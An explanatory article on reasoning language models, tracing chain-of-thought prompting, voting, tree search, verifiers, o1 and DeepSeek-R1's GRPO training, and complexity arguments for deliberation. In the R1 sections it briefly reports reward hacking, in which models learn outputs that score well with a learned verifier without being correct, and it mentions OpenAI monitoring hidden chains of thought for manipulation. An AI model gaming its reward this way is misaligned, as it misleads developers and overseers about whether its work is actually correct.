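# Reasoning models and the return of deliberation: does answering directly reach a limit on hard problems?

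## Two ways to produce an answer

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Until 2024, most of these models answered questions immediately, drawing on what training had stored in their weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 write out a long passage of working before they answer, and they do far better on hard mathematics and programming.

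Researchers disagree about how to interpret these gains. Some hold that hard problems require computation at the time of answering, so the performance of immediate answers must eventually level off. Others think the extra training mostly brings out reasoning the model could already do. A third group expects immediate answers to catch up as models learn from the results of slower reasoning. The disagreement predates language models and concerns the trade-off between working out an answer when it is needed and having worked out enough similar ones beforehand.

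### Tokens, passes and stages of training

A language model handles text as tokens, short pieces such as a common word, part of a rare word, or a digit or two. One run of the network, called a forward pass, takes in all the tokens so far and produces a probability for every possible next token. A sampling program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole text $x$ is therefore a product over its tokens, which Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, take as their starting point:

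$$p_\theta(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

A forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, so the next word of a nursery rhyme and the first digit of a hard sum get the same depth of computation. In the standard design, a model does more steps of computation on a question by writing more tokens, because each token becomes input to the passes that follow.

Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and may respond to a question with more questions. Instruction tuning, which trains the base model on requests and good replies, turns it into an instruction-tuned model. A reasoning model goes through one more stage, usually reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct outputs), in which it learns to write a long chain of thought before answering. A chain of thought is any series of intermediate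 steps that a model writes before its final answer. When a model answers a question $x$ directly, it samples the answer $y$ from $p_\theta(y \mid x)$. With a chain of thought, it first samples steps $z_1, \dots, z_n$ and then samples the answer from $p_\theta(y \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_n)$. The weights $\theta$ are the same in both cases, but in the second the answer also depends on the steps the model wrote after receiving the question.

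### Paying in advance

In *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, Gershman and Goodman (2014) use "amortized inference" to mean the flexible reuse of earlier inferences to answer related questions, which spreads the work of inference across those questions. They criticised the inference algorithms that psychologists had borrowed from computer science for being memoryless. These algorithms handle each question separately, so answering the same question twice takes as much computation as answering two different ones. People do not seem to work like that. Most viewers of a well-known, hard-to-read picture of a dalmatian struggle to make out the dog the first time but recognise it instantly afterwards.

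They tested this on 146 people recruited online. Each person saw a hierarchy of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe. They learned that an officer defects with probability 0.7 if his superior has defected and 0.3 if the superior stayed loyal, and then guessed who had defected. One of the harder questions contained an easier one as a step in its calculation. Among people who saw the easier question first, their answer to it helped to predict their answer to the harder one, with a correlation of 0.28. Among those who saw it afterwards, the correlation was −0.11, which was not distinguishable from zero. A second experiment found that people also responded faster when the easier question came first. The correlation of 0.28 is modest, and the experiments support only caching, which means storing a result and fetching it later. Machine learning has since broadened the term, usually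 using it for a network that has trained on many solved problems and maps a new problem straight to a solution.

Beren Millidge set this against its opposite in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post written at the AI safety company Conjecture. Direct optimization computes the best response on the fly for the situation at hand, the way a chess program unrolls a tree of possible moves. Amortized optimization learns a function from examples of problems and their solutions, and afterwards only evaluates it. Readers disputed the post's notation, but the contrast fits into two formulas. Let $U(x, y)$ score how good answer $y$ is for question $x$. Direct optimization computes

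$$y^*(x) = \arg\max_y U(x, y)$$

afresh for every $x$. Amortized optimization does its heavy computing during training. It chooses the weights that minimise the average loss $\ell$, a measure of error, between the network's outputs and known solutions:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x)} \big[ \ell\big(f_\theta(x),\, y^*(x)\big) \big]$$

From then on, the answer to any question $x$ is $f_{\theta^*}(x)$, and $U$ is no longer used. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) gives both formulas in nearly this form, but with an objective to minimise instead of a score to maximise.

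The word "direct" is confusing here because "direct optimization" is the slow method, which searches, while "answering directly", in the debate about language models, means the quick one. Clearer names are *amortized answering* for the quick method and *deliberation* for any computation done on the particular question before answering, such as trying, checking and revising steps. *Search* is a kind of deliberation that generates alternatives, evaluates them and chooses among them. *Test-time compute* means any computation used when a question is answered, as opposed to during training.

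Amortizing saves computation only if the network answers enough questions. Suppose that training takes 1,000,000 units of computation, an answer from the trained network takes 1 unit, and an answer found by search takes 101. The network then saves 100 units per question, so after 10,000 questions both methods have used 1,010,000 units. In practice the gap per question can be far wider. Amos reports that a network took 0.4 milliseconds to solve a batch of 1,024 optimization problems, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

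The calculation assumes that the two answers are equally good, and much of the dispute is about when they are. According to Amos, pure amortization tends to work best when the solution is predictable from the question, the space of possible answers is fairly small and the questions do not vary too much. Outside those conditions, search can produce better answers, though it can also take more computation. In computer vision, Reddy, Guerrero and Mitra (2022) found in *Search for Concepts* that direct optimization missed fewer correct decompositions of images into visual concepts than amortized methods, generalized better and typically needed less data.

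Millidge argues that with infinite computation, a direct optimizer would find the best answer, while an amortized one would arrive at the most accurate possible model of the solutions in its training data. For a base model, those "solutions" are whatever words came next in the text, right or wrong. If the data contain no good solution to a type of problem, a more accurate model of the data will not supply one, unless it happens to generalise well. This is the theoretical basis for suspecting that immediate answers level off. A commenter under the post objected that extra computation can also be used to generate more training data, which moves the limit.

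### One puzzle, worked twice

In the game of 24, a player gets four numbers, such as 3, 3, 8 and 8, and must write an expression that equals 24, using each number exactly once and only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

The quick response is 3 × 8 = 24, which is why the mathematics magazine Plus introduces the puzzle as looking too easy. It leaves a 3 and an 8 unused. Somebody who has met the puzzle before can do better at no more effort, and writes down

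$$\frac{8}{3 - 8/3} = 24$$

from memory. Both responses are amortized. One comes from a habit that fits most sums with a 3 and an 8 in them, the other from a stored solution to this very case.

Someone new to the puzzle of making 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8 has to search. The first step combines two of the numbers, and there are 14 ways to do it: four with the two 3s, four with the two 8s, and six with a 3 and an 8. That leaves three numbers, with at most 18 ways to combine two of them, and then two numbers, with at most six. There are therefore at most 14 × 18 × 6 = 1,512 sequences to try. No solution starts with the tempting 3 × 8, because it leaves 24, 3 and 8, which can't be combined to make 24. Starting with 8 − 3 = 5 can lead to 5 × 3 + 8 = 23, which is one short. Starting with 8 ÷ 3 works, because 3 − 8/3 is 1/3, and 8 divided by 1/3 is 24. Someone who ruled out fractions as unpromising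 would miss this solution at the first step. *3388*, on the schools site NRICH, credits a pupil who found it by going through every combination, using a spreadsheet to save time.

Finding an expression that solves the puzzle is laborious, but checking one takes only three operations, so a trivial program can act as a verifier (a program or model that judges whether an answer or a step is correct). The solution also does not change smoothly with the question. If one 8 becomes a 9, 8 × (9 − 3 − 3) works and no fraction is needed. This makes it harder to learn a mapping from questions to solutions, though not hopeless, because tricks carry over between puzzles. A player who knows that 3, 3, 7 and 7 can be solved with 7 × (3 + 3/7) has already learned to try a fraction.

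In May 2023 Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, on 100 of the harder games. It succeeded in 7.3% of attempts when asked for the expression directly. It did no better when asked to write a chain of three intermediate equations first, succeeding in 4.0%. About 60% of those chains had already failed after the first three words, such as "4 + 9", and the procedure had no step for correcting them. Sampling 100 chains and returning the most common answer, a method known as majority vote or self-consistency, had a 9.0% success rate.

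The researchers then built a search program around the same model. It prompted GPT-4 to propose possible next equations, prompted it again to label each resulting set of numbers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", kept the five most promising, and repeated this for three steps. The success rate rose to 74%, and to 45% when the program kept only one candidate at each step. Because the search used more computation than a single chain, a better comparison is with many sampled chains. At least one of 100 chains was correct in 49% of the games. (The share of problems for which at least one of *k* samples is correct is called pass@k.) Even with a perfect verifier to pick out the correct chain, sampling would therefore solve only 49% of the games, well below the search's 74%. However, the researchers had designed the three-step tree for this particular puzzle. Their result shows that GPT-4's judgments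 were good enough to guide a search designed by people, but not that the model can organise one itself.

### Three regimes, and why the middle one causes trouble

Most of what language models do lies somewhere between reciting a solution and running a tree search. It helps to separate three regimes.

A model gives an *immediate answer* when the first tokens it writes are the answer. In an ordinary reply with *short steps*, an instruction-tuned model writes a few lines of working first, either because the prompt asks for them or because worked solutions in its training text look like that. A reasoning model, which has been trained with rewards for reaching correct answers, writes a *long trained chain of thought*. This may run to thousands of tokens and often includes checks, abandoned attempts and fresh starts. The model can't delete what it has written, but it can identify a mistake in an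 earlier passage and start again. The short chains in the GPT-4 experiment were hardly ever long enough for that.

An ordinary model that writes 200 tokens of working before its answer gets 200 extra forward passes, each able to use the results of earlier ones. That is deliberation by the definition above, even though nobody trained the model to reason at length and the product is labelled "non-reasoning". A published gap between a reasoning model and an ordinary one therefore often reflects the difference between long, trained deliberation and short, untrained deliberation. It is weak evidence of what the network can do without deliberating. To measure that, an experimenter has to forbid the working and accept only the final answer, which many comparisons don't do.

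Ordinary replies are also getting longer. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (DatologyAI, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimates that average output grows about 2.2-fold a year for non-reasoning models and about fivefold for reasoning models, which now write about eight times as many tokens as non-reasoning ones. Part of the yearly improvement in "non-reasoning" models may therefore come from writing out more steps rather than from better amortization. The distinction also blurs within single products, since many now have an effort setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. According to DatologyAI, raising the setting from medium to high in OpenAI's models multiplies output tokens by 1.6.

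DatologyAI borrows Gershman and Goodman's term and describes test-time compute as "un-amortized inference", meaning computation that is repeated for every query. The company concedes that this is an analogy and does not match the technical meaning in statistics. The analogy is useful because it shows that work can move between training and query time. Distillation, for example, trains one model or mode to reproduce the outputs of a slower or stronger one, so that it can quickly give answers that previously required deliberation.

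*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) divides the extra computation used in deliberation into three kinds: extending one line of reasoning, generating several complete candidates, and exploring a structured space of intermediate states. Only the third resembles the tree search on the 24 puzzle. Researchers have not settled how best to divide a given computing budget among such methods. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) points out that most of them rely on rules of thumb, and nobody knows how close they come to the best possible use of the computation.

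### Why "return"

Early artificial intelligence was largely about search. From the 1950s, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon described problem-solving as searching a tree of partial solutions, using heuristics (rules of thumb) to choose the next branch. Deep learning replaced much of this with learned mappings. A network that classifies a photograph evaluates a function once, without trying alternatives. By the time Millidge wrote, this approach was so dominant that he thought people steeped in machine learning could find it hard to see that others exist. Game-playing programs such as AlphaGo were the main exception, combining search with learned mappings.

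Yao and colleagues explicitly present their method as a return to the work of Newell, Shaw and Simon. Reasoning models are a return in a narrower sense. Like the old programs, they spend computation on the individual question, but a learned network produces every step, one forward pass at a time, whereas the old programs followed search rules written by people.

Psychology makes a similar distinction between two ways of choosing. Habitual or "model-free" choice repeats actions that were rewarded in the past, which *Of goals and habits* describes as robust and needing little computation, but inflexible when circumstances change. Planned or "model-based" choice uses an internal map of what leads to what. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, devised a task that tells them apart. Each first choice leads to its associated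 second stage 70% of the time and to the other stage otherwise, and either stage may pay out money. When a choice leads to the less likely stage and that stage pays, habit favours repeating the choice, while a planner switches because the other option is more likely to lead back to that stage.

People did some of each. A later study with the same kind of task, *Model-Based Planning Deficits in Compulsivity Are Linked to Faulty Neural Representations*, also found a strong tendency to repeat rewarded choices (a regression coefficient of 0.55) and a smaller but clear sign of planning (0.20). The planning may not have helped them much. In the simulations of the original task in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, players who planned performed no more accurately than players who relied on habit.

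## How language models came to reason before answering

Between 2021 and 2023, researchers found several ways to make ordinary language models work on a question before answering it. None of these methods needed a new kind of network, and some needed no further training. The methods are now dated, but reasoning models still use most of their components.

### Writing the steps down, 2021 and 2022

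In 2021, large models could write simple programs but often could not predict what those programs would output. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, struggled to add numbers of more than three digits. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) attributed these failures partly to the model having to finish the whole calculation in one forward pass. Earlier researchers had designed networks that could run for a variable time. Nye and colleagues instead kept the existing architecture and trained the model to write intermediate steps into a "scratchpad" before the answer.

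For 29 + 57, the model first adds 9 and 7 and writes down 6 and a carry of 1. It then adds 2, 5 and the carry to get 8, and gives the answer, 86. Each pass has to do only a small part of the sum, and the written digits serve as memory for later passes. Because each intermediate result is written as a definite digit, small inaccuracies inside the network are less likely to build up.

The researchers trained models on 100,000 sums of up to eight digits. Models above a certain size learned to add when trained to write out the steps in a scratchpad, and they could also solve some sums of nine and ten digits. Models trained without the steps failed even at the largest size tested, a billion parameters. On a second task, evaluating polynomials, the scratchpad raised accuracy from 31.8% to 50.7%. The scratchpad needed enough training examples to help. With only 374 human-written Python problems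 for training, a model that traced each program line by line predicted the output correctly 5% of the time, compared with 10% for a model that answered directly.

Somebody also had to write out the steps of each new task as training data. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, avoided this training by putting eight worked examples in the prompt. Each example included its reasoning in ordinary sentences, and the model imitated the format on the next question. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM scored 17.9% when the examples showed only the answers and 56.9% when they included the reasoning. Both conditions used the same weights and questions, which makes this one of the cleaner comparisons between answering immediately and writing short steps first.

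Written steps help only if the model usually gets the individual steps right. Small models gained nothing from chain-of-thought prompting and often did worse, because they wrote fluent steps that made no sense. A 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model fell from 4.0% to 2.4% on the same problems. Even PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24 when asked how many 6-inch pieces come from 4 feet of wire. The largest version first converted the 4 feet to 48 inches and got 8.

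The improvement might have come simply from the extra forward passes. To test this, Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots before answering, with as many dots as there were characters in the equation that the problem called for. Accuracy stayed about where it was without any steps. It also stayed there when the models wrote their reasoning after the answer, so the worked examples were not just reminding them of relevant knowledge. The content of the steps mattered, at least for models that nobody had trained to make use of dots. (An equation is usually shorter than a full chain of thought, so the dots did not match its computation exactly.)

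### Voting, searching and checking, 2022 and 2023

A chain of thought is a single attempt, and one early slip can ruin it. Because sampling is random, the same prompt can produce many different chains. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 of them and took a majority vote. If chain $i$ out of $m$ ends in the answer $a_i$, the vote returns

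$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

which is the answer with the highest count. PaLM rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K.

The method relies on correct chains reaching the same answer and faulty chains reaching different ones. A correct answer that appears in 30% of samples wins if the other 70% are spread over many wrong answers, but loses if 40% of the samples give the same wrong answer. A plain vote also needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers, so it does not work for proofs or essays.

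Wang and colleagues also tried weighting chains by the probability the model assigned them, adjusted for length. This scored 74.1%, no better than counting answers. The model assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong chains, so the probabilities were a poor guide to correctness, and better selection would need a separate way to judge the chains.

Yao and colleagues got that judgment in their tree search on the game of 24 by prompting GPT-4 to assess partial solutions. Earlier search programs used either rating rules written by programmers, as in the chess computer Deep Blue, or ratings learned from data, as in AlphaGo. The tree search also kept several partial solutions under consideration at once, which, as *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, neither scratchpads nor chains of thought do. Asking GPT-4 to try again was much less effective. It solved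 only 27% of the games when the researchers told it that its expression was wrong and had it reflect and retry up to ten times.

But people had to set up the search separately for each kind of problem. For crosswords, each step filled in one word, and the program backed up whenever GPT-4 rated a remaining clue impossible to fill. For a creative writing task, GPT-4 drafted five plans and then chose the best by vote.

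The other way to get a judgment is to train a verifier. Outcome supervision trains it on whether the final answer is correct, which a program can check easily, but a solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Process supervision trains it on whether each step is correct, which requires people to read the steps. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI compared the two in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They collected 800,000 human labels on individual steps and used the resulting verifier to choose among many sampled solutions. This method solved 78% of a representative subset of MATH, a set of competition problems, and clearly beat outcome supervision.

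A year earlier, Uesato and colleagues had found that process and outcome supervision led to similar error rates on grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues explain the difference in results by scale. A small amount of process supervision works about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and it does better as the number of labels grows. In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced the work, OpenAI added that rewarding correct steps has the further advantage of training a model to write reasoning that people endorse.

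### o1 and what OpenAI kept back

With voting, tree search and trained verifiers, people or an outside program organised the deliberation. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) announced o1, a model trained to organise its own deliberation within a single chain of thought. OpenAI also released an early version, o1-preview.

The announcement only outlines the method. OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's chain of thought, and says that o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when one was not working. Two plots show that its accuracy on a mathematics exam rose with the amount of computation used for this training and for answering. Both plots show computation on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the amount by the same factor, so continued gains require rapidly increasing computation.

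OpenAI did not disclose the learning algorithm, the training questions, how it scored the answers, or the amounts of computation behind the plots. Outside researchers' guesses ranged from training only on successful chains of thought to running a full tree search during training.

OpenAI also hid the raw chains of thought from users, who saw a summary written by the model. It wanted to be able to monitor the chains, for example for signs of manipulation, and argued that this works only if it does not train them to comply with its policies. It did not want to show users chains without that training. It also cited competitive advantage.

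The headline results came from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question paper for the strongest high-school students in the United States. According to the announcement, GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, solved 12% of the problems on average. With one sample per problem, o1 solved 74%. A majority vote over 64 samples raised this to 83%, and picking the best of 1,000 samples with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. An appendix gives slightly different figures for GPT-4o, neither of which matches the 12%:

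| AIME 2024 | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| Majority vote of 64 | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |

Voting across 64 chains from GPT-4o closed very little of the gap with o1, which did far better with a single chain. However, GPT-4o normally writes short steps when given a mathematics problem, so its scores don't show how well it does when it answers immediately. OpenAI also did not say whether the two models started from the same base model, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with reasoning.

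The older techniques still improved results when combined with the new training. The scoring function behind the 93% is a verifier. In the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, a version of o1 with extra training in programming sampled many solutions to each problem and could submit 50 of them. Choosing those with the help of test cases and a learned scoring function earned 213 points, while random choices would have averaged 156.

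### Training R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the first detailed account of such training in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), which describes two models, R1-Zero and R1. For R1-Zero, the simpler experiment, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. It skipped the usual stage in which a model first imitates human-written solutions, because people tend to leave out their checking and rethinking when they write solutions up.

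DeepSeek gave the model a short template with instructions to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. To judge accuracy, a program compared the answer to a mathematics problem with the reference answer, or ran code against test cases. The format reward depended on whether the model had used the markers. The training questions included logic puzzles, such as the game of 24, and 26,000 mathematics problems. DeepSeek left out proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

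The reward did not depend on how good the reasoning was. DeepSeek decided against learned verifiers, for either outcomes or single steps, because in long training runs a model tends to find outputs that score well with the verifier without being correct. This problem, called reward hacking, is much less likely when the reward comes from a rule that compares two numbers.

A reward of 1 for a correct answer says little by itself, since on an easy question almost every attempt earns it. The learning algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), therefore compares attempts at the same question. The model answers each question $G$ times, and attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, receives the advantage

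$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards differ. DeepSeek used 16 attempts. Suppose that all 16 follow the format, so that the format reward is the same for each and cancels out, and that four are right. The mean is then 4/16 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The result depends on how hard the question is for the model at that moment:

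| Correct attempts out of 16 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

A rare success or failure has a large effect on the training. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, there is nothing to compare, so the model learns nothing about accuracy from that question. Training can therefore build only on questions the model already solves sometimes, which matters to the dispute over whether training adds any ability.

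The algorithm then changes the weights $\theta$ to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Let $\rho_i$ be the probability of attempt $i$ under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. GRPO maximises the average over many questions of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\Big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\Big) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

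Clipping removes the incentive to push $\rho_i$ further once an update has moved it beyond a set range in the favoured direction. The last term penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek gave this penalty a small weight ($\beta = 0.001$) and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could move far from its starting point over the whole run.

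An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network to predict how good an answer will be from the part written so far. DeepSeek explains that this prediction is difficult for long chains of thought because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. Comparing finished attempts avoids this problem and saves the memory the second network would need.

This stage has more in common with pretraining than it may seem. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, show that the main training methods share one form of update, in which a coefficient $c$ multiplies the change that would make a token more likely:

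$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_t c \; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to the token $y_t$ after the question and the earlier tokens. In pretraining, $c$ is 1 for every token in the text. If developers sample answers and train only on the correct ones, $c$ is 1 for those and 0 for the rest. In GRPO, leaving aside the clipping and the penalty, $c$ is the advantage, which can be negative, so training also makes wrong attempts less likely. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a decisive check and a pointless detour in the same correct solution are reinforced equally. Habits that occur more often in correct solutions become more common only over very many attempts. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million attempts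 in total.

### Longer answers, then readable ones

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 with one sample rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human participants. A majority vote over 16 samples reached 86.7%. The model wrote out its reasoning at both the start and end of training, so neither single-sample figure measures its accuracy when answering directly.

The model also wrote steadily longer responses, using hundreds to thousands of tokens on a problem. It checked its results, reconsidered earlier steps and tried alternatives more often, and at one point in training its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. DeepSeek had not written any of this into the reward. Presumably longer attempts were correct more often, so training made them more likely.

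DeepSeek attributes the growth entirely to the model's own adaptation, but the settings clearly contributed. DeepSeek capped responses at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, then raised the cap to 65,536, and both accuracy and response length jumped. An attempt that hits the cap before reaching an answer cannot receive the accuracy reward, so the old limit had probably been penalising some promising long attempts. The choice of algorithm may also have mattered. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that Proximal Policy Optimization usually applies its penalty for drift to every token, which can discourage long responses.

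R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek made R1 from the same base model in four stages. First, it had R1-Zero produce solutions to thousands of problems and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote the rest to match, and people checked the results. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on these examples. The second stage was reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language, which made the model slightly less accurate. The third was fine-tuning on a mixture of reasoning and general writing, and the fourth was more reinforcement learning, with added learned rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

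| Model | Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| R1-Dev1 | Fine-tuning on readable chains | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| R1-Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| R1-Dev3 | Fine-tuning on reasoning and general text | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning with preference rewards | 79.8% | 87.6% |

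Most of the improvement from the later stages shows up on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's replies to those of a reference model. The AIME score fell 19 points after the first fine-tuning, and the rest of the process did little more than recover that loss. On a Chinese mathematics olympiad, R1 scored 78.8%, below R1-Zero's 88.1%. DeepSeek used the learned rewards only for the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking.

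Some of what makes R1's reasoning seem human was a product decision. R1 writes "I" more often than R1-Zero because DeepSeek believed users find a first-person style more engaging. The company warns that this style may also lead people to trust the model too much, and that it is not evidence of human-like intelligence.

### Choosing how long to reason

R1 writes one token after another until it produces the marker that closes its reasoning, with no separate component deciding how long to think. Training has shaped how likely that marker is at each point, so R1 uses fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones, whereas a majority vote with a fixed number of samples makes the same number of attempts at every question. DeepSeek still saw R1 overthink simple questions, though it had deliberately taught the model some of its brevity by preparing training examples with only a sentence or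 two of reasoning for trivial sums such as 5 + 4.

The effort settings now common in products let the user or programmer influence the length too. Developers can build such a setting in two basic ways. They can cap the number of reasoning tokens, which makes the maximum cost predictable but may stop the model before it has finished. Or they can train the model to reason more briefly or at greater length when instructed, which leaves it free to vary the length from question to question. Either way, a model's score depends on the setting. OpenAI ran most of its o1 tests at the highest setting for test-time compute, so the 74% on AIME is what the model could reach with generous resources, and users at lower settings may have got worse results.

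Raising the effort from medium to high in OpenAI's models produces 1.6 times as many output tokens, according to DatologyAI. That takes far less computation than some older methods, such as generating the 64 chains per problem that took o1 from 74% to 83%. But a longer chain is not always better. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* notes that a scratchpad, the model's written workspace, grows with the computation and can become difficult to use reliably over long sequences.

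## The case that hard questions need deliberation

The results of o1 and R1 show that writing a long chain of thought helps. Some researchers make the stronger claim that no model can answer certain questions well without deliberating. In its strongest form, their argument concerns what a network can compute in a single forward pass:

1. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of operations one after another.
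2. Some problems take more dependent steps than that, meaning steps that each use the result of the one before.
3. Training cannot store the answer to every instance of these problems, because there are too many.
4. To answer them reliably, a model therefore has to do further computation on the particular question.

A learned mapping can be a general method rather than a list of stored answers. But even if a model has learned the right method, it still has to carry out the steps. If the method takes 500 steps, each depending on the one before, and the network can perform only 100 in sequence, a model that must answer at once cannot finish the method before answering.

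### Reasons from people who build the models

Noam Brown, who researched poker-playing programs before joining OpenAI, worked on o1. In a podcast interview soon after its release, Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, he described reasoning in terms of problems that benefit from more time and from considering more options, though he added that other people define it differently.

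Brown thinks the value of extra thinking depends largely on how easy an answer is to check. A Sudoku is hard to solve but easy to check, so someone with enough time could work through the possibilities. Two years of thought would not improve a guess at the capital of Bhutan, because checking the guess is as hard as making it. Brown calls the difference in difficulty between finding an answer and checking it a gap between generating and verifying. He thinks the gap is large for many problems in science and mathematics, which would help explain why o1 improved so much there. He also pointed out that AlphaGo played worse than the best humans if it had to move instantly.

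Brown also had a practical reason. Pretraining was becoming very expensive and people worried about running out of text, while hardly anyone had exploited computation at the time of answering. He concluded that the ceiling for AI was higher than many had thought, but he did not claim it was unlimited. In theory, a program could go through every possible proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, until it found the right one, but he acknowledged that longer thinking brings diminishing returns.

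His colleague Ilge Akkaya gave a different kind of example. Most people need pencil and paper to solve an integral, even if the answer is 1, because they simplify the expression line by line. The paper holds each intermediate result until they use it in the next line, and nobody in this example has to choose among options.

In his University of California, Berkeley, dissertation, *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time*, Snell (2026) argues that pretraining alone improves performance on the hardest mathematics and programming tasks far too slowly to reach a reasonable level at a practical scale, and that the supply of text is finite. He describes pretraining as compressing data into a "fast-acting reactive prediction engine", whereas computation at answering time produces long chains of inference about one particular case. His argument concerns what is practical, so it leaves open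 whether a large enough network could answer such questions in one pass. His own experiments also limit the argument, because extra computation at answering time beat extra pretraining mainly on problems of easy or intermediate difficulty.

The argument that some problems are impossible to solve by answering directly comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how the resources a problem requires grow with the length of the input.

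### Five cups and a ball

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, illustrate the theory with a list of swaps among numbered balls. The same problem works with a street performer's cups. Five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the cup in position 3. The performer makes eight swaps:

| Swap | 1↔3 | 3↔5 | 2↔4 | 1↔2 | 3↔4 | 2↔5 | 1↔4 | 4↔5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
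| Ball's position afterwards | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

A model that writes down the ball's position after every swap has an easy job. If $s_t$ is the position after swap $t$ and $x_t$ is the swap itself, each update is

$$s_t = \delta(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

where $\delta$ is a table of what every swap does to every position. With five positions and ten possible swaps, the table has 50 entries, few enough for a small network to learn by heart. The model looks up one entry per swap, however long the list is.

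A model that answers directly has to get from the list of swaps to "4" without writing out any steps. Storing the answer to every list soon becomes infeasible, since there are 100 million lists of eight swaps and $10^{20}$ lists of twenty. The model also can't pick out the relevant swaps beforehand, because whether a swap moves the ball depends on the swaps before it. Here, the last swap moves the ball only because the sixth one put it in position 5.

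A network can save time, however, by combining the swaps in pairs. The first two swaps together send the cup in position 1 to position 5, the one in 3 to 1, and the one in 5 to 3, regardless of where the ball is. The network can work out the combined effect of all four pairs at once, then merge the four results into two, and the two into one. In this example, the first four swaps move the cup in position 3 to position 2, and the last four move the cup in position 2 to position 4, so the cup that starts in position 3 ends in position 4. The method takes three rounds instead of eight steps. It involves more work, because the network has to follow all five cups through seven mergers, which takes 35 updates instead of eight, but much of that work happens in parallel.

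In general, $n$ swaps take about $\log_2 n$ rounds, so 1,024 swaps take ten. The number of rounds grows slowly, but a network's number of layers is fixed, so this method no longer fits into one pass once the list is long enough.

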